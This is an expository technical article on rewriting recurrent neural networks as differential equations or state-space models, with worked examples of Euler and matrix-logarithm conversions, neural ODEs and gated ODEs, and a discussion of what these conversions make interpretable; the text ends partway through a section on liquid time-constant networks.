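# Recasting neural sequence models as differential equations or state-space models: what becomes interpretable and what is lost

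## Recurrent networks, differential equations and state-space models: the background

A recurrent neural network is a model for sequences such as speech, text, sensor readings or recordings of brain activity. It takes in one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next as its only memory of earlier elements. The network is a dynamical system because the same rule updates its state at every step. Mathematicians studied such systems long before anyone trained a neural network, so researchers have repeatedly proposed rewriting the network as a differential equation, or as a state-space model of the kind engineers use, and applying the older tools to find out how it works. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Networks Inspired by Differential Equations*, list the poor interpretability of neural networks as one reason researchers take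 up the differential-equation view.

The proposal covers several different operations, though, and "finding out how it works" can mean several different things.

### The update rule

The standard form comes from a network that Jeffrey Elman described in 1990. Tiezzi, Casoni and colleagues (2024), in *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing*, write it as two equations:

x(t) = σ(A·x(t−1) + B·u(t))

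y(t) = ψ(C·x(t) + D·u(t))

Here u(t) is the input at step t, x(t) the hidden state and y(t) the output. Training adjusts the weights in the matrices A, B, C and D (D is optional, and Elman omitted it). The nonlinear functions σ and ψ act on each number separately; a common choice is the hyperbolic tangent, which maps any value to between −1 and 1. Everything the network retains about the past must pass through x(t), which Tiezzi and colleagues describe as an information bottleneck. This bottleneck keeps the computation per step constant regardless of sequence length. It also means that explaining a recurrent network is largely a matter of explaining how x changes over time. With 300 hidden units, A alone holds 90,000 weights, and reading them individually explains little about the network.

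### One leaky unit, written twice

Take a single unit that keeps part of its old value at each step and replaces the rest:

x(t+1) = (1 − α)·x(t) + α·φ(w·x(t) + v·u(t))

The leak rate α lies between 0 and 1, φ is again a bending function, w is the weight of the unit's connection to itself, and v is the weight of its connection to the input. The unit changes slowly when α is small, and when α equals 1 the first term vanishes, leaving the ordinary recurrent update.

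Neuroscientists often start from the other end, with a differential equation for the same unit:

τ·dx/dt = −x + φ(w·x + v·u)

dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The state moves towards the value of φ, faster the further away it is, and the time constant τ sets the overall speed.

Euler's method links the two. A computer cannot follow a continuous motion through every instant, so the method treats the rate of change as constant for a short time δ and takes one straight step:

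x(t+δ) ≈ x(t) + δ·dx/dt

Substituting the differential equation into this formula gives (1 − δ/τ)·x(t) + (δ/τ)·φ(w·x(t) + v·u(t)), which is the step-by-step rule with α = δ/τ. *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy* (2026) makes this substitution for a network of 4,096 units that computes a position from a record of velocities.

Livi (2025), in *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks*, sets the time constant and the step both to 1 and recovers the ordinary recurrent update. The ordinary network is therefore Euler's method applied to a differential equation, but with a step as long as the time constant, so it can behave quite differently from the equation's continuous solution. *Oja's plasticity rule overcomes several challenges of training neural networks* (2024) uses the leak to relate two research traditions. A network that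 keeps none of the old value at each step is the usual machine-learning network, and it approximates the continuous-time models of neuroscience when it keeps nearly all of that value.

The leak rate α can vary over time. Livi supposes that time in the input process runs at a changing speed. By the chain rule, that speed multiplies the whole right-hand side of the differential equation, and after an Euler step it takes the place of α. If the network computes the speed from its current state and input, α becomes a gate, which many recurrent networks use to control what they keep and what they overwrite. A gated unit's time constant therefore varies with the data.

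### A memory that loses a tenth at each step

Remove the input and the bending function, and let the unit keep nine tenths of its value:

x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t)

If the state starts at 1, it falls to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 over the first three steps, and to 0.35 after ten. Most of the vocabulary of dynamical systems applies even to this one-line rule.

The number 0.9 is the eigenvalue of the update, the factor by which it multiplies the state. A factor above 1 would make the state grow, and a negative factor would flip its sign at every step. With several units the update becomes a matrix, which has several eigenvalues, each belonging to a direction in the space of states. Suppose two units each keep 0.7 of their own value and receive 0.2 of the other's. Their sum then shrinks by the factor 0.9 per step and their difference by 0.5. The pair has a slow memory for the sum and a fast one for the difference,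 and neither 0.9 nor 0.5 appears anywhere among the weights. This is the simplest case of a real gain from the dynamical view. (Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, and the state then rotates as it shrinks or grows.)

Zero is a fixed point of the 0.9 update, meaning that a state that starts there stays there. It is also an attractor, because every other starting value moves towards it. A constant input shifts the fixed point without changing the rate of approach. If the factor is exactly 1 instead of 0.9, every value is a fixed point and the unit holds its number indefinitely. However, *Neural dynamical systems on ferroelectric compute-in-memory for real-time forecasting* (2026) points out that a constant bias in the input can make such an ideal integrator drift without bound, and adds a leak to stabilise it.

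In continuous time the unit obeys dx/dt = −x/τ. The right-hand side is the vector field, which gives the direction and speed of change at every state. Here the state moves towards zero, and it moves faster the further away it is. Solving the equation exactly gives the flow, x(t) = x(0)·exp(−t/τ). The time constant τ is the time the state takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. A solver is a numerical method that approximates the flow in finite steps, and Euler's method is the simplest.

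A recurrent network that multiplies its state by 0.9 at each step corresponds to different differential equations depending on how it is converted. Euler's formula gives 1 − 1/τ = 0.9, so the time constant τ is 10 steps. The exact flow multiplies the state by exp(−δ/τ) over a step of length δ, as *Neural dynamical systems on ferroelectric compute-in-memory for real-time forecasting* derives, so exp(−1/τ) = 0.9 and τ is about 9.5 steps. The difference is small here. After ten steps, the exact flow with τ = 10 leaves 0.37 of the initial state, and the network leaves 0.35. Coarse steps make the difference much larger. With τ = 10 and a step of 25, Euler's factor is −1.5, so the computed state alternates in sign and grows without bound, while the exact flow decays to 8% of its initial value after one step. A recurrent network's differential equation is therefore defined only once the conversion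 method is specified, and exact conversion has its own conditions.

Time constants are still useful because they can rule out some explanations of how a network holds information. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) starts each of 100 units with a leak rate of 0.02, describes this as a memory of 50 steps, and lets training change each unit's rate separately. In *Oja's plasticity rule*, the units keep 0.8 of their value per step and the task has a delay of 45 steps. With the leak alone, a unit would keep only about 0.00004 of its value over the delay (0.8 to the power 45), so the connections between units must carry the information.

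Nonlinear networks can produce chaos and several separate attractors, which a purely linear state equation cannot. Durstewitz, Koppe and Thurm (2023), in *Reconstructing Computational Dynamics from Neural Measurements with Recurrent Neural Networks*, show a model of working memory with two variables, the firing rates of an excitatory and an inhibitory population of neurons. It has two stable fixed points, and a stimulus pushes the state across the boundary between the regions that lead to them. Other attractors are closed loops, on which the state cycles forever, and chaotic sets, on which it stays within bounds but never repeats. A line of fixed points that attracts nearby states can hold a graded quantity, such as eye position. In up to three dimensions, one can draw the vector field and see the system's whole behaviour. Trained networks usually have far more dimensions, which is much of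 the reason they are hard to interpret.

### Two meanings of "state-space model"

In its general form a state-space model consists of a state equation and an observation equation:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

y(t) = g(x(t), u(t))

In continuous time, dx/dt replaces x(t+1). Elman's network already fits the state-space form, apart from minor changes of indexing, and Tiezzi and colleagues remark that recurrent networks are state-space models. Calling a recurrent network a state-space model therefore does not explain anything by itself. Any gain must come from restricting f and g or from methods that the state-space description makes available.

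Statisticians and control engineers add noise to both equations. *Deep Learning-based Approaches for State Space Models* (Lin and Michailidis, 2024) presents the linear Gaussian case before the neural versions. The equations become x(t+1) = A·x(t) + ε(t) and y(t) = C·x(t) + η(t), where the disturbances ε and η are normally distributed. Such a model is a hypothesis that the data are imperfect measurements of an unobserved state that changes over time. The analyst has to estimate both the matrices and the hidden states. Filtering estimates the present state from the measurements so far, and smoothing uses the whole record to improve the estimates of past states. Both give a probability distribution for each state, so the analyst knows how uncertain the estimate is.

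In deep learning, "state-space model" also refers to a type of network layer. The layer has a linear state equation, usually has no noise, and turns one sequence into another inside a larger network; Mamba is the best-known family. Lin and Michailidis date this line of work from 2021 and stress that its models are not meant to describe how the data arose. The hidden state of such a layer is an intermediate result of a calculation and need not estimate anything outside the network. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, warn that the term is also used for Kalman filters, hidden Markov models, Markov decision processes and recurrent models in general. A reader who sees it in a title should check for noise terms before assuming that the states refer to anything outside the model.

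*Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026) distinguishes these layers from an older idea, which treats a whole network as one differential equation. The classic example is the residual network, where each layer adds a correction to its input, just as an Euler step does, with depth as time.

### The network, the outside system and the choice of model

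The thing to be explained may be the network itself or the system it models. Durstewitz and colleagues contrast networks that learn a laboratory task with networks that learn from recordings. In the first approach, researchers train a network on the task an animal performs and then analyze how the network solves it. Their findings are true of the network but remain a hypothesis about the brain. In the second, called dynamical systems reconstruction, the network learns from measured time series and should then serve as a surrogate for the system that produced them. An explanation of the network is then also meant to explain that system, and it can be right about the network but wrong about the system.

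A low prediction error does not show that a model has captured a system's dynamics. Durstewitz and colleagues describe a reconstruction of a chaotic system that settles into a regular cycle at the system's dominant frequency. Its average prediction error can be fairly low although its dynamics are of a different kind. An excellent reconstruction can also have a large error, because two runs of the same chaotic system drift apart from tiny initial differences. Durstewitz and colleagues therefore compare long-run properties, such as the regions of state space that the trajectories fill and the frequencies they contain. Even a reconstruction that matches these properties need not contain the original equations. In one of their examples, a network built from linear pieces reproduces the behaviour of a spiking neuron whose equations include exponentials, but a single weight in the network may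 correspond to nothing in the cell.

Researchers can also choose between rewriting a trained network and training a new one in the desired form. An exact rewriting preserves the network's outputs, and therefore its accuracy, but the new form may not be easier to understand. Training in the new form produces a different model, which may be less accurate or slower to compute. Its equations, however clear, do not explain a network already in use, even if both models perform the same task equally well.

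### Transparency, post-hoc explanation and four tests

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers called models interpretable without defining the term. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined and still relies on his categories. He mainly distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else can be learned from it. A model can be transparent as a whole, if a person can work through its calculation in reasonable time; in its parts, if each input, weight and operation has an intuitive meaning; or in its training, if one can prove something about the result. Post-hoc explanations, such as a heat map of the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output, may not show how the model works.

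Recasting a network as equations aims at transparency, in the spirit of Cynthia Rudin's case for interpretable models, but does not guarantee it. Lipton argues that a linear model with very many inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and the same holds for a linear state equation with thousands of states. He also acknowledges that his division between transparency and post-hoc interpretability is not sharp. For example, researchers find a network's fixed points after training, but they do so to study its mechanism.

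Four tests help to tell a real gain from an apparent one.

Researchers can measure how readable a description is. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) gave people formulas and multiple-choice questions about their outputs, and counted the correct answers. People would do well on such questions about the 0.9 memory, but not about a matrix with 90,000 entries, whether or not the model is linear.

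A description of a model is faithful if it describes the computation the model actually performs. Lipton discusses a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and another puts the strategy into words. The second model learns from human players' explanations, so what it writes can be plausible and still misdescribe how the first one decides. Equations can also misdescribe the computation, but their error is easier to measure. For example, the Euler reading of the 0.9 memory is off by about 0.02 after ten steps, and a user can decide whether that matters.

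The third test is to retrain the network from different random weights, or on a fresh sample of data, and see whether the same account comes out, apart from harmless changes such as a new order of the units. Lipton notes that training provably reaches a unique solution for linear models, while deep learning has no such guarantee. If one run yields a line of fixed points and the next yields two separate fixed points, each account may correctly describe its own network, but neither is yet a finding about the task or the brain.

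The last and probably hardest test is whether the description predicts the effects of interventions. Suppose two networks each hold a number in memory, one at an isolated stable fixed point and the other on a line of stable fixed points. Undisturbed, both hold their values and look the same. After a small push in the direction of the line, the second network stays at its new value, while the first returns to its old one. Lipton describes a medical example of the same problem. A model learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death, which was true in the data because patients with asthma received more aggressive treatment. It would have become false once a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat. Testing a claim about a network this way takes a few lines of code, but testing a claim about an outside system requires intervening in that system, so a surrogate that has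 matched only undisturbed recordings has not yet passed the test.

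## Converting a trained network into a differential equation

A trained recurrent network, left without input, defines a map F from the state at one step to the state at the next. An exact conversion would be a differential equation whose solution from any state x reaches F(x) after one time step, Δt. If the same vector field does this for every state, the equation also matches the network at all later steps, because following the flow for 10Δt is the same as following it for Δt ten times. *Transformation of ReLU-based recurrent neural networks from discrete-time to continuous-time* (Monfared and Durstewitz, 2020) defines equivalence in this way and proves when piecewise-linear networks have it. Earlier work mostly used an approximation based on Euler's method.

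### Undoing an Euler step

Solving Euler's formula for the rate of change gives a candidate equation:

dx/dt = (F(x) − x)/Δt

The equation's right-hand side is zero exactly where F(x) = x, so it has the same fixed points as the network, but it may behave differently near them. For example, a network that multiplies its state by −1.5 at each update, the factor from the coarse Euler step, diverges, while the solution of its equation decays to zero.

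Jordan, Sokół and Park (2019), in *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*, apply the formula to the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common network with two gates. The update gate z sets how much of its old value a unit keeps, and the reset gate r scales the old value before it enters the new one. For one unit without input or bias, the update and its continuous version are:

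x(t+1) = z·x(t) + (1 − z)·tanh(U·r·x(t))

dx/dt = (1 − z)·(−x + tanh(U·r·x))

The continuous version is much easier to classify. Jordan and colleagues show that a single unit, with a bias allowed, has only three kinds of flow, all of which end at a fixed point. It can have at most two stable fixed points. With two units, they found up to 11 fixed points, as well as cycles. They then trained two-unit networks to forecast 29 steps of various systems, and the networks learned the cycle of a standard neuron model.

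They also note that a one-dimensional differential equation cannot oscillate, although a one-dimensional discrete update can. For example, a one-dimensional GRU with both gates set to 1/2 and U set to −8 ends up alternating between about 0.26 and −0.26, while its continuous version settles at zero. The classification therefore reliably describes a GRU only when the state changes little per step, for instance because the update gate is close to 1.

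The looser reading of gates as adjustable time constants is safer. It applies to the GRU and the older long short-term memory network (LSTM), whose forget gate holds a value almost indefinitely when near 1 and clears it when near 0. According to *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), researchers recognised this interpretation only after both designs existed, and neither treats time as continuous.

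Niu, Chuang and Horesh (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in the Eye of Differential Equations*, go beyond Euler's method to Runge–Kutta solvers, which evaluate the vector field several times per step and combine the results. They match LSTMs, GRUs and two other kinds of recurrent network to generalised Runge–Kutta schemes, and derive sufficient conditions for stability from the match. For the LSTM, however, the scheme's coefficients contain the forget and input gates, so they change with the data. An ordinary Runge–Kutta method has fixed coefficients, chosen so that it converges to a definite flow as the steps get shorter. The match classifies the update rules but does not supply a differential equation whose flow the network follows.

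### One linear rule per region

The exact result concerns the piecewise-linear recurrent network, or PLRNN:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + W·max(0, x(t)) + h

The diagonal matrix A holds each unit's weight on its own past value, W holds the connection weights, and h is a constant bias. The function max(0, x), known as the rectifier or ReLU, leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

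As long as no unit changes sign, every rectifier either passes its value or blocks it, and the whole update is linear:

x(t+1) = W_k·x(t) + h

Here W_k is A plus the columns of W whose units are positive. Each pattern of signs defines one region k of the state space, so M units give 2^M regions, or 1,024 for ten units. When one unit changes sign, one column of W_k changes. That column multiplies the unit's value, which is zero at the boundary, so the update has a kink there but no jump.

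Within a region, the task is to find a linear differential equation dx/dt = V_k·x + b_k that does in time Δt what the update does in one step. The flow of such an equation multiplies the state by the matrix exponential exp(V_k·Δt) and adds a constant. Setting the multiplier equal to W_k and the constant equal to h gives the formulas of Monfared and Durstewitz:

V_k = log(W_k)/Δt

b_k = −V_k·(I − W_k)⁻¹·h

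I is the identity matrix, and log is the matrix logarithm, the inverse of the matrix exponential. If W_k has a full set of eigenvectors, the logarithm keeps the eigenvectors and replaces each eigenvalue with its logarithm. In the formula for the bias, (I − W_k)⁻¹·h is the fixed point of the update, and b_k makes the vector field zero there.

For a single unit with the factor 0.9, the logarithm is −0.105, so the state decays at a rate of 0.105 per step. A state that starts at 1 is at 0.949 halfway through the first step. If the unit also has a bias of 0.5, its fixed point is 5 and the continuous bias is 0.527. Undoing an Euler step would have given a decay rate of 0.1 and a continuous bias of 0.5, with the same fixed point. The logarithm also always preserves stability, because an eigenvalue with absolute value below 1 becomes a decay and one above 1 becomes growth.

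The formulas require W_k to be invertible. If W_k has an eigenvalue of zero, it maps different states to the same state in a single step, which the flow of a differential equation cannot do. Monfared and Durstewitz expect a conversion to exist under almost all conditions, which is reasonable for matrices with arbitrary entries, but some networks have zeros by design. If A is zero, as in an ordinary ReLU network written in this form, every blocked unit leaves a column of zeros in W_k, so the conversion can work only in the region where all units are positive.

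An eigenvalue of exactly 1 makes I − W_k impossible to invert, so the formula for the bias breaks down. Networks with long memories need such eigenvalues, and two further theorems cover them. V_k is still the logarithm, now with an eigenvalue of zero, and the bias becomes

b_k = (∫ exp(V_k·s) ds)⁻¹·h

with the integral running from 0 to Δt. If the network is a single unit with the factor 1, this reduces to h/Δt, a steady drift.

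### A factor of −0.9

Negative eigenvalues are a more serious obstacle. A unit multiplied by −0.9 at each step goes from 1 to −0.9, then to 0.81 and −0.73. A continuous path from 1 to −0.9 has to pass through zero, but a state that starts at zero stays there, and two solutions of a well-behaved differential equation cannot meet. Kuehn and Kuntz (2023), in *Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs*, use this argument for the map from x to −x and show that it holds even if the vector field changes with time. They also prove, more generally, that a smooth flow can stretch and bend space but cannot turn it into its mirror image.

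The logarithm of −0.9 is the complex number −0.105 + πi, and its imaginary part describes a rotation. With a second variable y, the rotation becomes real:

dx/dt = −0.105·x − π·y

dy/dt = π·x − 0.105·y

The state starts at x = 1 and y = 0 and makes half a turn around the origin per step while it shrinks, so x is 1, −0.9 and 0.81 at successive steps, exactly as in the network. Halfway through the first step, x is 0 but y is 0.949, so the path avoids the origin. The network has no variable corresponding to y, and y is zero at every step, which is the only time the network has a state to compare it with.

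V_k is therefore a real matrix only if the negative eigenvalues of W_k come in equal pairs. If W_k lacks a full set of eigenvectors, the Jordan blocks for those eigenvalues must also come in matching pairs. For example, two eigenvalues of −0.9 can share a rotation, but −0.9 and −0.5 cannot. Training hardly ever produces two exactly equal eigenvalues, so a single negative one in a region usually rules out a real equation with the same number of variables. Negative eigenvalues are useful to networks, for example for recording whether the number of ones so far in a sequence is odd.

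The rotation is also not unique. One and a half turns per step would give the same values of x at every step as half a turn, but different values in between. Any pair of complex eigenvalues has the same ambiguity, so a state that turns by 60 degrees per step might equally have turned by 420. The usual convention is to take the slowest rotation, but nothing in the network justifies this choice. A frequency read off the converted equation therefore depends partly on the convention.

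Chaos makes the mismatch of dimensions larger. A one-dimensional update can be chaotic, while a differential equation whose vector field does not change with time needs at least three dimensions for chaos. A PLRNN with a single unit is enough:

x(t+1) = 2·x(t) − 4·max(0, x(t)) + 1

Between −1 and 1 this is the tent map, a textbook example of chaos. Its factor is 2 for negative states and −2 for positive ones, so no real one-dimensional equation can reproduce it for positive states. It also sends −0.25 and 0.25 to the same value, 0.5, which a one-dimensional flow cannot do. Added variables can get around this by keeping the two states apart while their values of x coincide, but the equation then preserves a difference that the network erases. Kuehn and Kuntz prove that a flow with enough added variables, followed by a linear readout, can reproduce one application of any continuous map. Monfared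 and Durstewitz leave maps like the tent map, along with matrices that have no inverse, to future work.

Extra dimensions can also make a conversion trivial. Kuehn and Kuntz recall a classical construction that turns any smooth map F with a smooth inverse into a flow with one added variable, a clock. The state x stays fixed while the clock runs from 0 to T, and the space is glued together so that the point x at time T is the same point as F(x) at time 0. The differential equation only advances the clock, and the gluing contains the network's whole computation. So the existence of an equivalent differential equation doesn't explain how a network computes. The logarithm is more informative because it uses the network's own variables and keeps the eigenvectors of each region.

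### Four converted networks

Monfared and Durstewitz convert four PLRNNs. The smallest has two units and approximately solves the addition problem, a standard test of long memory. The network receives a stream of random numbers between 0 and 1 and a stream of markers, and has to add up the numbers that arrive during two marked windows of six steps each. Its update, leaving out the inputs, is:

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + max(0, x₂(t))

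x₂(t+1) = 0.01·x₂(t) − 0.995

The second unit rests near −1, where the rectifier blocks it. A marked input lifts it above zero, and the first unit then adds its value to the running total. The phase portrait shows the vector field as arrows over the plane of the two variables. Every arrow points towards a horizontal line at the resting value of x₂, and the flow on that line is zero. This is a line attractor, and the position along it stores the sum. In the example run, the numbers in the two windows sum to about 2.7 and 3.4, and the state ends at the combined total.

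The picture makes the mechanism easy to see, but in a network this small the factor 1 on x₁ and the blocked rectifier already imply that the total does not change. The conversion adds a comparison of speeds, since the factor 0.01 becomes a time constant of 0.22 steps while x₁ does not decay at all. When variables differ this much in speed, an analyst can assume that the fast ones have already settled and study only the slow ones. Monfared and Durstewitz count this method among the main advantages of continuous time.

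The other three networks have ten units each. One imitates the van der Pol oscillator, an equation with a single stable cycle. All its matrices meet the conditions, and the continuous curve passes through the network's states at every step. The phase portrait is less informative here because it shows only two of the ten variables, and Monfared and Durstewitz caution that it is not enough to fully judge whether states converge to the cycle.

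They also use this network to look for a grazing bifurcation, a sudden change of behaviour that occurs when a cycle just touches the boundary of a region. In discrete time, finding the corresponding event means solving an equation that nests the update inside itself as many times as the cycle has steps. In continuous time, the conditions for the point of contact are fairly direct. When they lower two weights of the converted equation past a critical value, the simple cycle changes into one that closes only after two rounds.

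The third network imitates the chaotic Lorenz system, and its continuous version produces the familiar two-winged attractor. The conversion was not strictly exact, because the computed matrices had small imaginary parts that Monfared and Durstewitz set to zero. Their small size suggests rounding error, since an unpaired negative eigenvalue would contribute a large imaginary part. As with any chaotic system, only the shape of the attractor can confirm the match.

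The last network had learned from brain scans taken every three seconds while people performed a cognitive task. The continuous version produces a smooth curve at ten times that resolution, but its smoothness is not evidence that the added values are right, because no measurements exist at those times. A more reliable benefit is that the conversion gives time constants in seconds, which a neuroscientist can compare with known processes. For example, at three seconds per step, a decay factor of 0.9 per step corresponds to a time constant of about 28 seconds.

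### Steps that cross a boundary

The theorems cover a single step that starts in a given region. Monfared and Durstewitz state that the result for many steps follows immediately. This is true if each step uses the equation of the region where it began throughout the step. But in a differential equation in the usual sense, the rate of change depends only on the current state, so the equation would switch to the new region's as soon as the state crossed the boundary.

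The addition network shows how much this matters. With a step of length 1, the formulas give the following equations when x₂ is positive:

dx₁/dt = 4.65·x₂ + 3.67

dx₂/dt = −4.61·x₂ − 4.63

When x₂ is zero or negative, the second equation stays the same and the first becomes dx₁/dt = 0. The original update had no jump at the boundary, but in this vector field the speed of x₁ jumps from 3.67 to 0 there.

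Suppose an input has raised x₂ to 0.5 and no further input follows. The network adds 0.5 to the total and sets x₂ to −0.99. Applying the equations for positive x₂ throughout the step gives exactly these values, but x₂ falls below zero after less than a tenth of the step. If the equations switch at that point, the total grows by only 0.42. For single inputs between 0.1 and 1, switching makes the stored amount about 14 to 20% too small. If the equations do not switch, the final values are correct, but the total rises by about 0.88 during the step before falling back to a gain of 0.5. The network has no corresponding rise, so values between samples can mislead even when the conversion is exact at the samples.

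Part of the account holds either way. The network still has the line attractor, because it and the equation have the same fixed points inside each region, with the same stability around them. Their trajectories also match at every step while they stay within one region. Conclusions about motion between regions are less secure, including the one about the grazing bifurcation, which depends on what happens at a boundary. The original network may not change its behaviour at the same weights as the equation. There may not even be a PLRNN that corresponds to the altered equation, because converting the altered matrices back can give neighbouring regions whose matrices differ in more than one column, which cannot happen in a PLRNN.

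The later paper *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Brändle, Eisenmann et al., 2026) trains such networks in continuous time from the start and treats the boundaries explicitly. Its algorithm computes when the first unit changes sign, then continues from there with the next region's equation. One could simulate a converted network in the same way and compare its long-run behaviour with the original's, which would show whether the crossings matter in a particular case.

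## Models trained as differential equations, and their dependence on the solver

A model built as a differential equation needs no conversion. Researchers choose a vector field with adjustable weights, let a solver compute the outputs, and train the weights until the outputs fit the data. They can then apply the tools of dynamical systems directly to the vector field. How much they learn depends on the number of dimensions, what the rest of the model does, and whether the solver computes the flow of that vector field.

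### Encoder, vector field, solver, decoder

Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, started from the residual network, whose layers act like Euler steps. With ever more layers and ever smaller steps, the sequence of layers becomes a differential equation:

dh/dt = f(h(t), t)

Here f is a neural network. The input sets the starting state h(0), a solver follows the equation to a final time T, and h(T) is the output. Training requires the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight affects the error. Storing every solver step to compute the gradient takes a lot of memory, so Chen and colleagues solve a second differential equation backwards in time, which gives the sensitivity of the error to the state at each moment. Memory use then stays constant however many steps the solver takes. The amount of computation still grew during training,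 because each forward pass needed more evaluations of f. The backward pass needed about 0.8 times as many evaluations as the forward pass, according to a correction that Chen and colleagues added in 2026. Earlier versions of the paper gave a ratio of about one half because of a logging bug.

"Neural Ordinary Differential Equations" introduces a latent ODE for time series and tests it on 1,000 noisy spirals in the plane, half of them clockwise. The model received 30, 50 or 100 points from each spiral.

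The encoder, a recurrent network with 25 hidden units, reads the observations from last to first and produces a probability distribution for the initial hidden state, a vector z(0) of four numbers. The vector field is a network with 20 hidden units that gives dz/dt for any state z. It is the same for all spirals and does not change with time. The solver follows the vector field from z(0) to each time that has a measurement or needs a prediction, so the measurements need not be evenly spaced. The decoder, another network with 20 hidden units, turns each state into a point in the plane. With 30 observed points per spiral, the latent ODE's prediction error was 0.16, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary recurrent network. With all 100 points, the errors were 0.13 and 0.18.

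Differences between predicted spirals are easy to explain because every spiral follows the same vector field, so any difference must come from the initial states. Chen and colleagues plotted the hidden trajectories and found two clusters, one for each direction of rotation. When they varied one dimension of z(0), the decoded spiral changed from clockwise to anticlockwise. Because they intervened on the model, this result supports a claim about what that dimension does.

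The other parts are harder to interpret. The vector field has only 184 weights, but it has four dimensions, and a plot of two of them doesn't show how the other two affect the motion. The encoder is an ordinary recurrent network, and the differential equation does not explain why it assigns a particular initial state to a given set of noisy points. The decoder determines what a hidden state means in terms of the data, and a different decoder could go with different hidden coordinates. Only the solver is a textbook algorithm, but its errors become part of the model.

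### Recovering known chaotic systems

Accurate predictions of spirals do not show that the hidden motion resembles anything outside the model. Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath (2022), in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, tested this on systems with known equations. They simulated the mildly chaotic, three-variable Arneodo system and used its state to set the firing rates of ten artificial neurons. The models received only the random spikes of these neurons, in 1,600 segments of 70 time steps. All the models had the same type of encoder and readout, but some used a GRU to update the hidden state and others used a neural ODE.

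A neural ODE with three dimensions reproduced the firing rates about as well as a GRU with ten. But a model can reproduce the rates and still have hidden dynamics that the true system lacks. Versteeg and colleagues therefore measured how much of the variation in each model's hidden state a linear function of the true state could explain. It explained 94% for the three-dimensional neural ODE and 69% for the best GRU, which had 50 dimensions. Nearly a third of that GRU's hidden variation thus had no linear counterpart in the true system, and an analyst studying it would spend part of the effort explaining dynamics that the true system lacks.

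The fixed points confirmed the difference. The low-dimensional neural ODEs had fixed points whose eigenvalues mostly matched the true ones. The large GRUs had many extra directions in which states converged, and their trajectories began far from the attractor and moved towards it. However, every model missed a fixed point of another chaotic system, the Rössler system, that lay far from the recorded trajectories, where no data constrained the learned vector field. They also struggled with the central fixed point of the Lorenz system, which few trajectories approach.

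The correct number of dimensions is unknown for real recordings, so an analyst might choose the number beyond which the fit stops improving much. This rule would have given the correct number, three, for the Arneodo and Rössler systems, where adding more dimensions barely improved the fit to the spikes. For the Lorenz system, it would have led to a model with superfluous dynamics, because models with five or ten dimensions fitted substantially better than those with the correct three.

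Continuous time contributed little to the neural ODE's advantage. Versteeg and colleagues replaced the solver with a single Euler-like step per time bin and found no important loss in performance. Performance fell sharply when they either stopped adding the old state to the update or replaced the network inside the update with that of an ordinary recurrent network. The number of units in a GRU fixes both the dimension of its state and the complexity of its update, whereas the network f can be any size while the state keeps three dimensions. The advantage therefore came from combining a small state with a flexible update, which a discrete recurrent network can also do. The solver also made training about four times slower than for the GRU, an hour instead of 15 minutes, and the discrete version removed this slowdown.

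### A memory small enough to draw

Kim, Can and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs*, used the same combination to obtain networks whose whole vector field fits on a page. Their equation adds a gate:

τ·dh/dt = G(h, x)·(−h + F(h, x))

F and G are neural networks, x is the input, and G gives each dimension of the state a value between 0 and 1. Since G is never exactly zero, it changes how fast the state moves but not where the fixed points are. Where G is close to zero, the state barely moves, whatever its value.

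Kim and colleagues tested memory with the flip-flop task. Each channel emits brief pulses at random times, and the network must keep reporting the value of the latest pulse in every channel. For two channels, they trained a gated neural ODE with two dimensions. When the pulses could only be +1 or −1, the flow field had four stable fixed points, one for each pair of values, and each pulse moved the state to the correct point. When the pulses could take any value from −1 to 1, the flow field contained a square in which the state hardly moved. The position within the square stores the two numbers, and the model has no other dimensions in which a different mechanism could operate.

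The flow field also predicted how the network would behave on new inputs. Kim and colleagues trained a network on pairs of simultaneous pulses whose values, plotted as coordinates, lay in a ring between radius 1 and radius 2. The flow field showed a filled disk, which implied that the network could also store values in the ring's hole, even though they were absent from its training data. The network did store values between radius 0.5 and radius 1, with a mean squared error of 0.005. Outside the disk, between radius 2 and radius 4, the error was 0.49. Below radius 0.5 it was 0.028, because the network tended to treat weak pulses as no input. A flow field drawn without input cannot reveal this failure, because it shows where the state can rest but not how far a pulse moves it.

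Other architectures could also solve the task, but only with more dimensions. In a version with three channels and pulses of any size, the gated neural ODE was the only six-dimensional network to reach an error below 0.01, while the others stayed at 0.025 or above. A GRU also got below 0.01 with 100 dimensions. But the 100-dimensional networks, including the gated neural ODE, spread their activity over more than ten principal components, although the task needs only three dimensions. A large network can therefore perform well without finding a solution simple enough to draw.

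Kim and colleagues counted any state whose speed was below 0.01 as a fixed point, but a state that kept moving at that speed would travel a distance of 1 in 100 units of time. Because the gate in a gated network can slow down every state, the square may be a region of slow drift rather than a set of true fixed points. The square explains how the network remembers over the delays in the task but does not guarantee memory over much longer ones.

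### Time constants that depend on the input

Gating also underlies liquid time-constant networks, whose developers have made some of the strongest claims of interpretability. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, in *Liquid Time-Constant Networks*, describe each neuron by the equation

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)·x + f·A

where A is a constant and f is a nonlinear function of the input and of the network's state. The equation borrows its form from models of neurons that communicate without spikes: −x/τ is a leak, and f·(A − x) is the current through the synapses. If f is held constant, the neuron approaches a resting value exponentially, with

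effective time constant = τ/(1 + τ·f)

resting value = A·τ·f/(1 + τ·f)

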